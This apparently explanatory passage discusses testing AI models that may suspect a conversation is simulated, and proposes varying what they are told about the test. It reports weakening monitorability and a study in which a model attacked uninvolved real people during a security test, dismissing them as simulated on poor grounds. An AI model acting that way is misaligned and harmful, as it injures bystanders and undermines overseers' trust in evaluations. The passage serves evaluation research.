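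Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Researchers could instead vary the suspicion directly by telling some copies of the model that the conversation tests politeness, telling others that it tests arithmetic, and telling the rest nothing. Each group would face both hostile and civil users. If insults make the model ruder by the same amount in all three groups, suspicion is unlikely to explain the effect.

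When a model may suspect that a conversation is simulated, a rude reply is still better evidence than a polite one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is simulated. By the same reasoning, a model that insults a user it believes to be fake might also insult a real user it mistakes for a fake one.
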